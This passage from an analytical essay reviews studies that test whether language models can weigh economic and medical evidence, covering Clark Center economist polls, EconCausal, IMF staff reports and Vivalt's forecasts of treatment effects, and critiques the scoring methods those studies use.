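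*AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that carries out a whole meta-analysis, a statistical combination of studies. It has a separate component for publication bias, and one of its prompts asks for an interpretation of the result "in 2-3 sentences". Including this step is better than skipping it, but two standard corrections gave 0.00 and −0.04 in the invented example, and a reader would need to know why one was chosen over the other. Models can also make claims that aren't based on the studies. *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) reports that when researchers asked for only the results of the primary studies, the answers became much shorter and still were not always based on those results.

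Polzak and colleagues tested whether AI models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane, a non-profit known for careful reviews of medical evidence. They gave 24 models 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, along with the studies behind each answer. A model had to say whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there was too little data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched Cochrane 62% of the time. It agreed with Cochrane on 92% of questions where every study, taken alone, pointed to Cochrane's answer, and on 41% of those where none did.

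We would expect this from a system that is better at reporting agreement than at deciding which studies to believe. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek V3 itself decided whether each study agreed with Cochrane, and the models often had only abstracts. But the models did worst where Cochrane called the effect uncertain, and they generally tended not to choose that answer. Prompting them to consider study design and grade the evidence did not remove the pattern.

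In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. The best score was 3.17 out of 5, from Gemini Flash 2.5 with retrieved abstracts. It scored 2.10 with only the title, so access to the studies helped. They then reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All seven models wrote coherent conclusions from the false findings, and their scores fell to about 1. The false abstracts agreed with one another, so nothing in them revealed the reversal, and a non-specialist would probably have believed them too. A specialist might have noticed that the results contradicted everything else known about the treatment. People defer to a judge to benefit from that kind of background knowledge, which the models did not use on this test.

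The most recent evidence comes from biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell, and up to 16 results from related experiments. A direct experiment that the models did not see determined whether the hypothesis was supported. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rank the supported one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Both models can evidently get some useful information from mixed evidence. But their stated probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time, and the models tended to change their probabilities by more than the evidence justified. The order of the results also affected their answers.

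Training helped a good deal. Igoe and colleagues trained a much smaller open model to give accurate probabilities, and one version reached 82% on the ranking measure. When they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it largely lost the ability to tell good hypotheses from bad. Each area supplied 32,000 training examples with known answers. Labour economists have nothing comparable for disputed policies, so it remains unknown whether the same training could produce a good judge of minimum-wage research.

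### An early comparison with climate experts

For *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 questions from a survey of almost 800 researchers in December 2023. Its answers agreed with the majority of experts on eight of ten statements about carbon pricing. Salekpay and colleagues judged ChatGPT less biased than the experts, whose views varied with their discipline and sometimes contradicted the evidence. They also thought ChatGPT was closer to the truth on two points where it disagreed with the experts, the effectiveness of emissions trading and the inefficiency of subsidies and direct regulation.

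Their main criticism was that ChatGPT seemed to weight all information equally, without enough regard for relevance. It rated effectiveness, efficiency, equity and political feasibility all as "extremely important" for judging a climate policy, and only 6.5% of the experts did the same. But how much equity should matter compared with cost is a value judgement, so these equal ratings are weak evidence of how a model weighs a strong study against a weak one. ChatGPT's own account of its sources is no better evidence. The result fits the later experiments on repetition and weak evidence, but alone it supports only a suspicion about a model that is now nearly three years old.

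### Do human experts skip the same steps?

A defender of AI judges could reply, with good reason, that few people meet this standard. Researchers and journals create publication bias, and models inherit it. Scientists had already written broad conclusions in 108 of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used. Schuster and colleagues note that people, too, find a statement more believable after hearing it twice. These tests also often compared models with Cochrane reviewers or specialists writing for other specialists. The models might have done much better against a press office or a campaign leaflet.

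If economists, like models, tend to count studies instead of weighing them, that is a good reason not to trust an economist's casual opinion too much. But it doesn't support the claim that a model weighs evidence better because it has learned from more of it. More studies won't correct this tendency in either economists or models.

Human experts have also built procedures because they know they skip steps. A Cochrane review rates the certainty of each finding and lists the studies behind it, so a critic can find the step that went wrong. Software can follow a procedure too. Kurate, for example, links each grade to a passage in a trial's registration, protocol or published report, so a critic can check the grade. A critic can't check an ordinary chatbot's one-paragraph verdict on the minimum wage this way, even if the chatbot uses the same model.

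## Do models agree with economists, and what happens where economists disagree?

A reader who can't check a chatbot's verdict step by step can still compare it with what economists conclude. Gürdal and Torul made this comparison on a large scale in *Silicon Experts*. Their results seem to show that models do about as well as economists overall but badly on contested questions, though their scoring method accounts for part of both findings.

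### The panels and the prompt

The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets polls three standing panels of prominent economists: one American, one European and one that specialises in finance. Members respond to a proposition about economic policy or markets by choosing an answer from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree" or giving no opinion, and they rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The center publishes each vote under the economist's name. On one proposition in its *AI, Innovation and Society* poll, Veronica Guerrieri of Chicago Booth voted "Agree" with a confidence of 7, and Patrick Honohan voted "Strongly Agree" with a confidence of 1.

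Gürdal and Torul collected 534 polls from November 2011 to January 2026. They dropped propositions that were not about economics or that contained links or images, which left 885 propositions and 45,983 responses from 179 economists. Nearly half of the propositions were about international economics, finance or public economics.

They then put the propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. In a single prompt, they told each model that it was an expert academic economist answering an "IGM poll question" (IGM is the panel's former name). They asked for one of the five answers, one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers left optional reasoning modes off, although two of the DeepSeek models reason at length by default. Current products often reason before they answer, so the results may understate what those products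 can do.

The prompt also names a poll whose results are public, so a model that saw those results in training could repeat them without reasoning about the economics.

### Matching the most common vote

The share of models' answers that matched the panel's modal vote ranged from 45.2% (Grok 4.1) to 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash). Random guessing among five answers would match 20% of the time. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one step of the modal vote on 96.6% of propositions, but a model that always answered "Agree" would also be within one step whenever the modal vote was "Strongly Agree", "Agree" or "Uncertain". Experts who gave an opinion chose "Agree" 41% of the time, so always answering "Agree" would probably produce a fair number of exact matches too. Gürdal and Torul don't report how many, so it's hard to know how much of a 60% match rate reflects knowledge of economics.

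The experts' own votes matched the modal vote 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models matched it more often. This doesn't show that the models are better economists. Suppose that on every question, six members of a ten-member panel vote "Agree" and four vote "Uncertain". The members' average match rate is then 60%, however skilled they are. A model that had learned only which answer most economists choose would score 100%.

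The scoring penalizes models for rarely choosing "Strongly Agree". They chose it only 0.1% of the time, so they missed almost every proposition on which it was the experts' most common vote. Models also differed widely in how often they chose "Uncertain". Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it about a third of the time and Grok 4.1 less than 1% of the time, compared with 21% for the experts.

Every model matched the panel less often on propositions about what someone should do than on those about how things are. The gap ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3. Since "should" questions also depend on values, a mismatch on them isn't necessarily an error about economics.

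### Disagreement or the date?

Match rates fell for polls after 2019, most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Models may have seen less text about recent questions, or recent questions may divide economists more. To separate these explanations, Gürdal and Torul measured how far the 15 models' answers were, on average, from the modal vote on each of 872 propositions, in steps on the five-point scale.

With nothing else in the equation, each later year added 0.007 steps of error, or about a tenth of a step over the whole period. This trend was only weakly significant. They then added two measures of disagreement: the standard deviation of the experts' votes, which is larger when votes are more spread out, and the percentage of experts who chose "Uncertain". The fitted equation was:

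Error = constant + 0.002 × years since 2011 + 0.431 × standard deviation of votes + 0.008 × % "Uncertain"

The effect of the year shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions rather than recent ones, because the training text no longer points clearly to one answer. That seems a fair interpretation of the year effect, but the equation explains only about 9% of the variation in error, so it leaves out most of what makes a proposition hard for models.

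The conclusion about disagreement has a bigger problem. When votes are spread out, almost anyone will be further from the modal vote, including the experts. Suppose that 40 economists vote on two propositions:

| Proposition | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Average member's match rate | Average member's distance from the modal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 36 | 4 | 0 | 90% | 0.10 steps |
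| Contested | 16 | 14 | 10 | 40% | 0.85 steps |

If a model answered like a randomly chosen panel member, its match rate would fall from 90% on the settled proposition to 40% on the contested one, and its error would rise by 0.75 steps, even though its economics would be no worse than the panel's. The standard deviation of the votes is 0.30 for the settled proposition and 0.79 for the contested one. With those figures, the fitted equation predicts that the models' error would rise by only about 0.4 steps. The votes are invented, so this establishes nothing definite about the real panels, but the regression is compatible with models whose error rises less than economists' does when the profession divides.

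The answer key is also less stable on questions where economists disagree. If two of the 16 economists who agreed with the contested proposition had chosen "Uncertain" instead, that would have become the most common vote, and a model that answered "Agree" would have been marked wrong instead of right.

Gürdal and Torul nevertheless write that model accuracy "deteriorates disproportionately" when experts are divided. To support this, they would need to compare models with individual economists on the same contested propositions, but they don't report that comparison. The 52.4% figure for experts covers all propositions, contested or not.

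Their paper does allow a rough estimate of how often experts matched the modal vote on contested propositions. On the third of propositions with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen experts gave the same answer 31.2% of the time. That probability equals the sum of the squared vote shares, which can't be larger than the biggest share or smaller than its square. The modal vote's average share on these propositions was therefore between about 31% and 56%, and an average expert would have matched it roughly that often. (The same calculation for all propositions gives 39% to 63%, and the actual figure is 52.4%.) On some of the most contested topics, the models' match rate fell below 40%, which could be well below the experts' rate or slightly above it.

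A better test would leave out one economist at a time, take the most common vote among the others, and score both the omitted economist and the models against it. The votes needed for this are already public. Lee and colleagues gave some of their questions about published findings to individual economists as well as models, but to only three economists.

### Polls published after training ended

If a model's answers depend only on what others have written about each question, its error should jump for polls published after its training cutoff. Gürdal and Torul tested this with a regression discontinuity, a method for detecting a sudden change at a threshold. They compared polls from the 18 months before each model's cutoff with polls from the 18 months after. They tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, because only older models have enough polls after their cutoffs.

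Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 steps at the cutoff, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real jump. Claude 3 Haiku's error fell by 0.053 steps, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers take the Gemini result as a sign that the model relied on precedents it had memorised. They add that the Claude result doesn't prove that Claude didn't do the same, because a test can miss a real jump.

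The method assumes that nothing else changed at the cutoff. If polls became more divisive at that point, error would have risen anyway. As a further test, the researchers measured how closely each model's reasoning repeated the wording of the proposition. Claude 3 Haiku repeated it less after the cutoff, while Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated it somewhat more, though the increase was not statistically significant.

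Both models are several generations old, and the test cannot show whether a model memorised the poll results or was trained on more text about the older questions. Still, a match rate measured on old polls may overstate how well a model will do on a dispute that began last month.

### Confidence, and who had more reason for it

The models reported an average confidence of 7.47 out of 10, against 5.78 for the experts. Despite this higher confidence, 13 of the 15 models had a lower expected calibration error than the experts, counting a confidence of 7 as a 70% chance of matching the modal vote. The table's last column adds a comparison that Gürdal and Torul don't make, showing the Brier score that each would have got by always stating their overall match rate as their confidence.

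| | Match rate | Average confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 67.4% | 0.061 | 0.238 | 0.231 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 64.9% | 0.101 | 0.247 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 84.8% | 0.206 | 0.270 | 0.229 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 84.1% | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.248 |
| Experts | 52.4% | 57.8% | 0.218 | 0.321 | 0.249 |

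Gürdal and Torul reconcile the two findings by arguing that models are well calibrated on settled questions and severely miscalibrated on contested ones, and that the settled questions dominate the average. This may be right, since in some of the most contested areas of finance and macroeconomics the models matched the panel much less often but remained highly confident. But the researchers don't report separate calibration errors for settled and contested questions. They report how much more often a model matched the panel when it was more confident. On the most contested third of propositions, this relationship was strong for Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but close to zero for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

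Another explanation concerns the experts rather than the models. The calibration error treats an economist's confidence as the probability of agreeing with colleagues, but economists were rating their confidence in their own answers. Honohan's "Strongly Agree" with a confidence of 1 counts as a 10% chance of matching the panel, so he would look badly underconfident if most of his colleagues had also strongly agreed. An economist who is sure that the majority is wrong looks badly overconfident. Gürdal and Torul find that experts at the highest confidence levels match the modal vote less often than those at moderate levels, and suggest that the most confident economists are often in the minority.

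These two kinds of mismatch cancel out in the experts' average confidence, which exceeds their match rate by only 5.4 percentage points. Of the 15 models, only GPT-5.2 has a smaller gap. The mismatches don't cancel out in the calibration error, so the experts look worse there. The experts also use much more of the ten-point scale than the models do. These results therefore don't show that models know the limits of their knowledge better than economists know theirs.

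The Brier scores are a more direct guide for deciding which verdicts to trust. Only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the 0.25 that a model would score by stating 50% confidence on every answer. None of the 15 models beat the score it would have got by stating its own match rate as its confidence every time. Even the model with the widest gap was, on average, only 0.57 points out of 10 more confident in its matching answers than in its mismatches.

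Some models lowered their confidence when economists disagreed. For each extra step in the standard deviation of the votes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence by about 2.5 points out of 10 and Grok 4.1 by about 0.7. Users therefore learn little from a high confidence score from Grok 4.1 about whether economists agree.

### Models agree with each other more than economists do

Two models gave the same answer to a proposition 69.4% of the time on average, while two experts did so 39.1% of the time. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more often (70.8%) than models from different companies (69.2%).

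Part of the gap arises because models use fewer of the available answers. About 60% of their answers were "Agree", so two models answering independently with the same frequencies would match about 44% of the time. Experts spread their votes more widely, so two of them would match by chance only about 28% of the time. Models therefore agreed about 26 percentage points more often than chance, and experts about 11 points more often. Adjusting for chance narrows the gap between models and experts, but it is still large.

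Models could also agree often because they all find the right answer. Gürdal and Torul checked this by looking at the propositions that divided economists most, where the right answer seems less likely to be obvious. Models still agreed with each other 61.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the experts. The models could still have been right, but shared training text seems a more likely explanation for their agreement.

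A user who asks Gemini after ChatGPT therefore gets a less independent opinion than a second economist would give. If both models give the same verdict on the $20 wage, most of that agreement was predictable before either answered.

### Two measures of lean that point in opposite directions

Economists sometimes contrast a "freshwater" tradition, associated with Chicago and more favourable to markets, with a "saltwater" one, associated with universities near the coasts and more favourable to government intervention. Gürdal and Torul classed panel members from Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater and those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. Among economists who had answered the same proposition, they then checked whose votes the models matched.

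Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match a freshwater economist, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater economist, than an economist from neither group. For GPT-5.2, the two figures were nearly equal, at 1.8 and 1.9 points. Ten of the 15 models were more likely to match freshwater economists than saltwater ones. Thirteen were also more likely to match Nobel laureates than other panel members, by up to 3 points.

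These differences are small, and ideology may not be the cause. All 15 models were less likely to match economists who reported high confidence, and they hardly ever chose "Strongly Agree". A group whose members tend to vote "Agree" rather than "Strongly Agree" would match the models more often, whatever its politics. Nobel laureates would also match the models more often if they vote with the majority more than other members do.

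The second measure uses the models' reasoning instead of their votes. Software converted each model's one or two sentences of reasoning into numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how closely the reasoning resembled sample arguments for each of the five answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote arguments in the style of three economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of Hoover. On the 346 propositions where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the simulated Acemoglu, and only Grok 4.1 was slightly closer to the simulated Cochrane.

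Gürdal and Torul suggest that models' reasoning may resemble that of saltwater economists while their votes resemble those of freshwater ones. But the measure of reasoning may be inaccurate. The positions it infers from the models' reasoning match the panel's modal vote only 28% to 38% of the time, far less often than the answers the models chose do. The researchers take this as a sign that models' reasoning is more extreme than their votes, but an unreliable conversion from text to votes would also lower the match rate. The simulated economists are also all Claude's imitations. If its imitation of Cochrane is a caricature, most models will seem closer to Acemoglu.

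This evidence does not establish which way the models lean on economic policy. The results show that the answer can depend on the measure used, which is a good reason to compare models' errors with published findings instead of with schools of economists. A less disputed finding is that all 15 models matched American panel members more often than European ones, by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training text with more American commentary would explain this, and European users asking about European policy might want to bear it in mind.

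### A comparison with economists at the IMF

The Clark Center propositions are a sentence or two long, but economists often have to judge long documents. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) tested models on 543 staff reports from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF usually writes one such report a year on each member country's economy. The reports date from 2016 to 2024, excluding the two pandemic years.

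IMF economists had assessed how well each report dealt with links between the financial system and the rest of the economy. They rated its main analysis, its assessment of risks and its policy advice from 1 to 4. They also answered 40 yes-or-no questions about each report from 2022 onwards. Ganum and Atashbar gave the reports and the same questionnaire to several OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They counted a model's rating as accurate if it and the economists' rating were both 3 or above, or both below 3.

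| Model, 2024 reports | Accuracy on ratings | Match on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 76% |
| o1 | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 81% |

Newer models did better, but the researchers also improved the prompt when they moved on from GPT-4o. The new prompt included examples of economists' justifications for high and low ratings. Some of the gain may have come from those examples.

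The models rated reports too generously. They gave high ratings to nearly all of the reports that the economists rated highly, but also to many that the economists did not. Their accuracy therefore depended heavily on how many reports the economists rated highly. The published error rates imply that the economists rated only about 19% of the 2019 reports at 3 or above. Rating every report low would have been 81% accurate that year, while o1 was 44% accurate. By 2024 the economists rated about 54% of reports highly, and o1's accuracy had risen to 75%. A model that rates too many reports highly will look more accurate when the economists rate more of them highly too, so the improvement isn't strong evidence that the models were good judges of quality.

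Some of the disagreements arose because models read a question too literally. One question was whether a report covered financial policies beyond a given list. Models often answered yes because the report mentioned, for example, crypto regulation or deposit insurance. The economists generally answered no because they did not count a mention as substantive discussion. An experienced reviewer knows how much discussion is enough, but this was not written in the question.

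The models had, on average, an estimated 80% chance of matching the economists on factual questions, 71% on open-ended ones and 7% on ratings. The ratings figure is low partly because ratings could vary by a tenth of a point. On overall ratings of the 2024 reports, GPT-5 was within half a point of the economists 66% of the time and within one point 91% of the time. On the yes-or-no questions, it matched the economists 81% of the time and reported an average confidence of 88%.

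Ganum and Atashbar point out that their human benchmark isn't an objective standard. The economists may have known things about a country that the report didn't mention, and may have graded each report against the others, while the models saw one report at a time. The paper also doesn't report how often two economists agreed about the same report. GPT-5 would be about as good as a colleague if economists agreed with each other on 82% of the yes-or-no questions, but much worse if they agreed on 98%. Ganum and Atashbar recommend using models as preliminary or second reviewers under human supervision, which seems sensible given how rarely the models gave a report a bad mark.

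### What newer models have shown

The newest model in *Silicon Experts* is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several stronger models have appeared since. The evidence on these models comes from comparing their answers with study results, not with the most common vote. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra to predict the results of economics studies.

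Vivalt gave the models plans that researchers had registered before running their experiments. She asked the models to predict the size of each effect and to give a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The models could not search the web. She used only studies whose results first appeared after a model's training cutoff, and excluded any whose findings had come out earlier in a talk, an abstract or the press. That left 1,459 effects from 36 papers, of which 862 effects from 21 papers were recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra.

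Half of Astra's predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. (Dividing by the standard deviation of the outcome allows comparison of effects on, say, earnings and exam scores.) Most effects are small, so even a simple guess would often be close. On the same 21 papers, Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The older GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030 and the other models about 0.023, so the latest gains were modest.

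For every model except GPT-5.1, the predicted ranges contained the reported effect between 75% and 83% of the time, close to the intended 80%, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. This makes the ranges much more informative than the confidence scores in *Silicon Experts*. The difference may be partly because the models are newer, but it may also be because asking for a range of effect sizes is clearer than asking for confidence from 1 to 10, and because Vivalt mostly used the models' highest reasoning settings.

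She did not ask economists to predict the same effects, so the results don't show whether the models are better or worse than experts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes a design that allows this comparison for economic statistics. Models estimate figures such as real GDP or consumer prices shortly before their official release. The researchers compare those estimates with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate from a panel of professional economists in the final week before release. Three tests found no evidence that the models simply copied the consensus.

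Neither design deals with questions like the one about California's $20 wage. An official release settles what GDP was, at least until the next revision. In 34 of Vivalt's 36 papers, the researchers randomly assigned people or groups to a treatment, which removes most of the disagreement about which groups to compare. The other two papers, on school phone bans and on limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, compared trends in different places, as the California studies do. Two papers are too few to show whether the models predict such results as well as they predict the results of randomized experiments.

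## Can models tell what studies found, and do their errors lean one way?

A model can match economists' votes by learning what economists usually say. Predicting a study's result is a different test, because the result may surprise economists. EconCausal, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses findings from eight leading economics and finance journals. Each question gives a treatment (such as a subsidy), an outcome (such as the share of people who buy insurance) and a short description of the setting. The model has to choose the sign of the effect the study reported from four options.

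### One question in three versions

One item is about whether government spending raises output. According to its description, the study combines evidence on stimulus cheques with data on changes in US government spending between 1981 and 2008. The description also mentions deficit-financed spending and "monetary accommodation", which means the central bank does not raise interest rates enough to cancel the effect. GPT-5.2 answered "positive" and explained that spending adds to demand and accommodation lets output rise.

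The second version adds the finding of a related study, which used US data from 1955 to 2014 and reported a positive effect. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer. In the third version, the researchers falsely labelled the related study's effect as negative, without telling the model. GPT-5.2 still answered "positive" for the target study, but it attributed the related study's supposed negative effect to a different combination of monetary and fiscal policy. Someone reading the answer would have been given a false claim about the literature and a plausible explanation for it.

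The description of the setting may also help a model guess the answer, since accommodation is a textbook condition for spending to raise output. A language model wrote these descriptions from the full papers, including the results, although other models then checked that they did not reveal the answer. On 273 findings, the descriptions raised the 19 models' average accuracy only from 68% to 74%, so the names of the treatment and outcome were evidently enough for most of the correct answers.

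### How good is 84%?

The best scores on the first version were 83.9% in economics, from Gemini 3 Flash, and 83.1% in finance, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 19 models averaged 69% and 67%. A model that always answered "positive" would probably score about 57% in economics and 56% in finance. This estimate comes from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, whose scores across the four categories are almost exactly what that strategy would produce. The average model is therefore only 11 or 12 points better than a fixed answer, while the best models are about 27 points better.

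Lee and colleagues also trained a simple statistical program to predict the sign from the words in each question. It scored about 47% in the main test and 50% when they trained it on papers up to 2019 and tested it on later ones. They conclude that simple word associations alone can't explain the models' performance. That seems plausible, but the program is a weak baseline because it does worse than always answering "positive".

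Averaged across versions of the test, models correctly identified 78% of positive findings and 64% of negative ones, but only 35% of mixed findings and 19% of insignificant ones. This is a serious weakness in the minimum wage dispute, where one side cites studies reporting that employment did not fall. A model that nearly always predicts an effect will tend to contradict those studies, whatever their quality.

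Part of this may be sensible guessing. Only about a tenth of the findings in the first version seem to be mixed or insignificant, so a forecaster who wanted the highest score would rarely choose either. Whether a result is significant also depends on how many people or firms the study covered, which a short description may not include. Leading journals may also publish few insignificant results, in which case a model that predicts an effect has accurately learned what they publish. None of this helps a user who wants to know whether a policy has any effect.

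A smaller test suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation. The researchers removed the setting from each question and gave GPT-4o an extra answer option, "Unknown". It chose that option only 7% of the time in economics and 9% in finance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may choose it more often.

### When a related study points the other way

For the second version, Lee and colleagues found 415 pairs of studies on comparable treatments and outcomes. The two studies reported the same sign in 291 pairs, so a program that copied the related study's sign would be right 70.12% of the time. The 19 models averaged 74.75%, but five of them, including GPT-4o, did worse than copying.

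On the other 124 pairs, copying the related study's sign always gives the wrong answer. The models averaged 44.27% accuracy on these pairs and gave the related study's sign 44.06% of the time, so on average they were about as likely to repeat the misleading finding as to answer correctly. Accuracy varied widely between models, however, with Gemini 3.1 Pro getting 81% of these questions right and Qwen3 8B getting 14%.

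Low accuracy on these pairs doesn't prove that the models reasoned badly. If related studies agree 70% of the time, a careful economist should give the related study some weight, and she will then do worse when it misleads. A fairer test is whether seeing the related study improved the models' accuracy overall, and it did not. Without it, they averaged 75.10% on the same 415 questions. With it, their accuracy rose about 4 points on the pairs that agreed and fell nearly 12 on the pairs that disagreed, which almost exactly cancelled out overall. A forecaster who weighed the evidence well should have gained at least a little, by relying on the related study when she was unsure and on her own judgement otherwise.

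The researchers also gave the models an unrelated finding. This lowered accuracy by about 4 points whether or not the finding's sign matched the right answer, so extra text does some harm by itself. Related findings lowered accuracy more when their sign differed from the right answer's and raised it somewhat when the signs matched, which suggests that the models were using their content.

Statistical methods also have difficulty generalising from related studies. In an older collection of development programmes, Vivalt predicted each study's effect from other studies of the same programme and outcome. Half of the predictions missed by more than 0.093 standard deviations. GPT-6 Astra worked from study plans in a newer and different sample, and half of its predictions missed by more than 0.053. The samples are too different for a direct comparison, but Vivalt's result suggests that an average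 of earlier studies is not an especially high standard.

### Three economists take the test

Three economists each answered ten questions from every version of the test. The table compares them with the average closed model (one that its developer does not release for others to run) on the same questions.

| Version | Economists | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Setting only, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% |
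| Setting only, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| With a related study | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| With a related study of a different sign | 47.2% | 36.3% |
| With a false sign for the related study | 23.3% | 50.3% |

The economists did better than the models on questions where a related study suggested the wrong answer. This is the skill a user would most want from an expert, but the comparison is far too small to establish a difference. Even the 70% in the third row comes from only 30 answers, so from sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. Two of the three economists also co-wrote the paper, and the questions often fell outside the economists' specialities.

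The last row is the least useful measure of judgement, because an economist who reads that a published study found a negative effect has good reason to believe it, even when the researchers have falsified the sign for the test. On the questions that all three answered, they agreed with each other only a third of the time when the related study's sign was falsified, compared with 87% when it was genuine.

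### Had the models already read the answers?

The papers in EconCausal go back to 1991 and many are famous, so a model might remember a result instead of predicting it. Lee and colleagues tested this by showing models 68 questions and asking which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the title, the journal and at least one author for 78% of them. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 47%. These three models were also the most accurate at predicting signs in economics, as one would expect if memory contributed to their scores.

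There is also evidence against this explanation. Within each model, recognising the paper had no clear relationship with getting the sign right. GPT-5.2 recognised only 7% of the papers and still scored about 73%. Better models may know more about both papers and economics. But 68 questions are too few to detect a modest benefit from memory, and a model may remember a finding without remembering who published it.

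New papers are a better test. The researchers assembled 101 more pairs whose target paper came out as a working paper after August 2025. Closed models averaged 73% on these, down from 78%, while open models, which anyone can download, rose from 69% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 21. Memory might explain some of the declines, but the new pairs may also be harder. Some of the new results may also have been in the training data, because economists often present results well before the working paper appears.

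Vivalt screened for such early disclosures, so her results are the best available answer to the objection. The models recognised some results from papers she had excluded because their findings were already public, so they do remember some findings. They reported recognising none from the papers she kept. In case they had seen some of those results anyway, she also removed the papers that each model had predicted most accurately, up to about half of the sample. The remaining predictions were still better than guessing the average effect in the other papers. So models can predict some findings they haven't read, but this doesn't show how much of the 84% on EconCausal comes from memory.

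Another concern is that models helped to write the answer key. GPT-5 mini extracted the findings from the papers, and three other models scored the results and discarded 27% of them. One of the three was Gemini 3 Flash, which then achieved the top score in economics. The filtering may have raised its score by removing findings that it tended to misread. Economists checked 206 findings and approved 87% of those that survived the filtering. Most of their objections concerned matters such as whether a finding was central to the paper, and they rated the sign as at least mostly right for about 98% of all the findings they checked. Errors in the key therefore probably explain few of the models' mistakes on the first version. The pairing of studies is less certain, since economists checked only ten candidate pairs and agreed with the model's decision on eight.

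### Findings on which the two camps disagree

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors favour one side. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking four models what sign two kinds of economist would expect for each EconCausal finding. One kind favours government action to correct market failures and reduce inequality, and the other favours markets and limited government. The expected signs differed on 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. A higher minimum wage is a typical case, because pro-market economists expect it to lower employment and pro-intervention economists often do not.

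The four models did not see the papers' results, but they saw the titles, which sometimes reveal the results, and they may already have known the papers. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted 94% and 98% of them. They only had to say whether a proposed label was valid, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen the labels themselves.

Closed models averaged 60.8% on the contested findings and 74.5% on the rest. Open models averaged 51.7% and 63.8%. This looks like strong evidence that models do worse where ideology matters, but 178 of the contested findings matched neither side's expectation, presumably in most cases because the study found a mixed or insignificant effect. The published averages imply that closed models got only about 21% of these right. On the other 878 findings they scored about 69%, which is 5.5 points below their score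 on uncontested findings instead of nearly 14. (The uncontested set contains some mixed and insignificant findings too, so the true gap is probably somewhere between the two figures.)

Among those 878 findings, 507 supported the intervention side and 371 the market side. Closed models were 8.5 percentage points more accurate on findings that supported the intervention side, and open models were 14.2 points more accurate. Of the 20 models, 17 showed this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 (by 3.3 points), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.9 points) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.4 points) were more accurate on findings that supported the market side.

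The gap also varied by subject. It was 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade. Labour economics, which includes the minimum wage, was in between. Some of these groups are small, with 38 findings in trade and 101 in healthcare, so the ranking may not be reliable.

The gap is probably not due to market-side findings being harder to predict. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each finding, then matched 352 findings on each side by subject and difficulty. The average gap for all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. Rewording the prompt also made little difference, so wording is an unlikely explanation too, but these checks leave another explanation open.

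### What a guesser would score

Of the published findings, 57.7% support intervention and 42.3% support markets. Someone who knew these shares but no economics could guess at random, choosing the intervention side 57.7% of the time and the market side otherwise. They would be right on about 57.7% of the findings that support intervention and 42.3% of those that support markets. This gap of about 15 points is larger than the average gap for either group of models, even though the guesser has no ideology.

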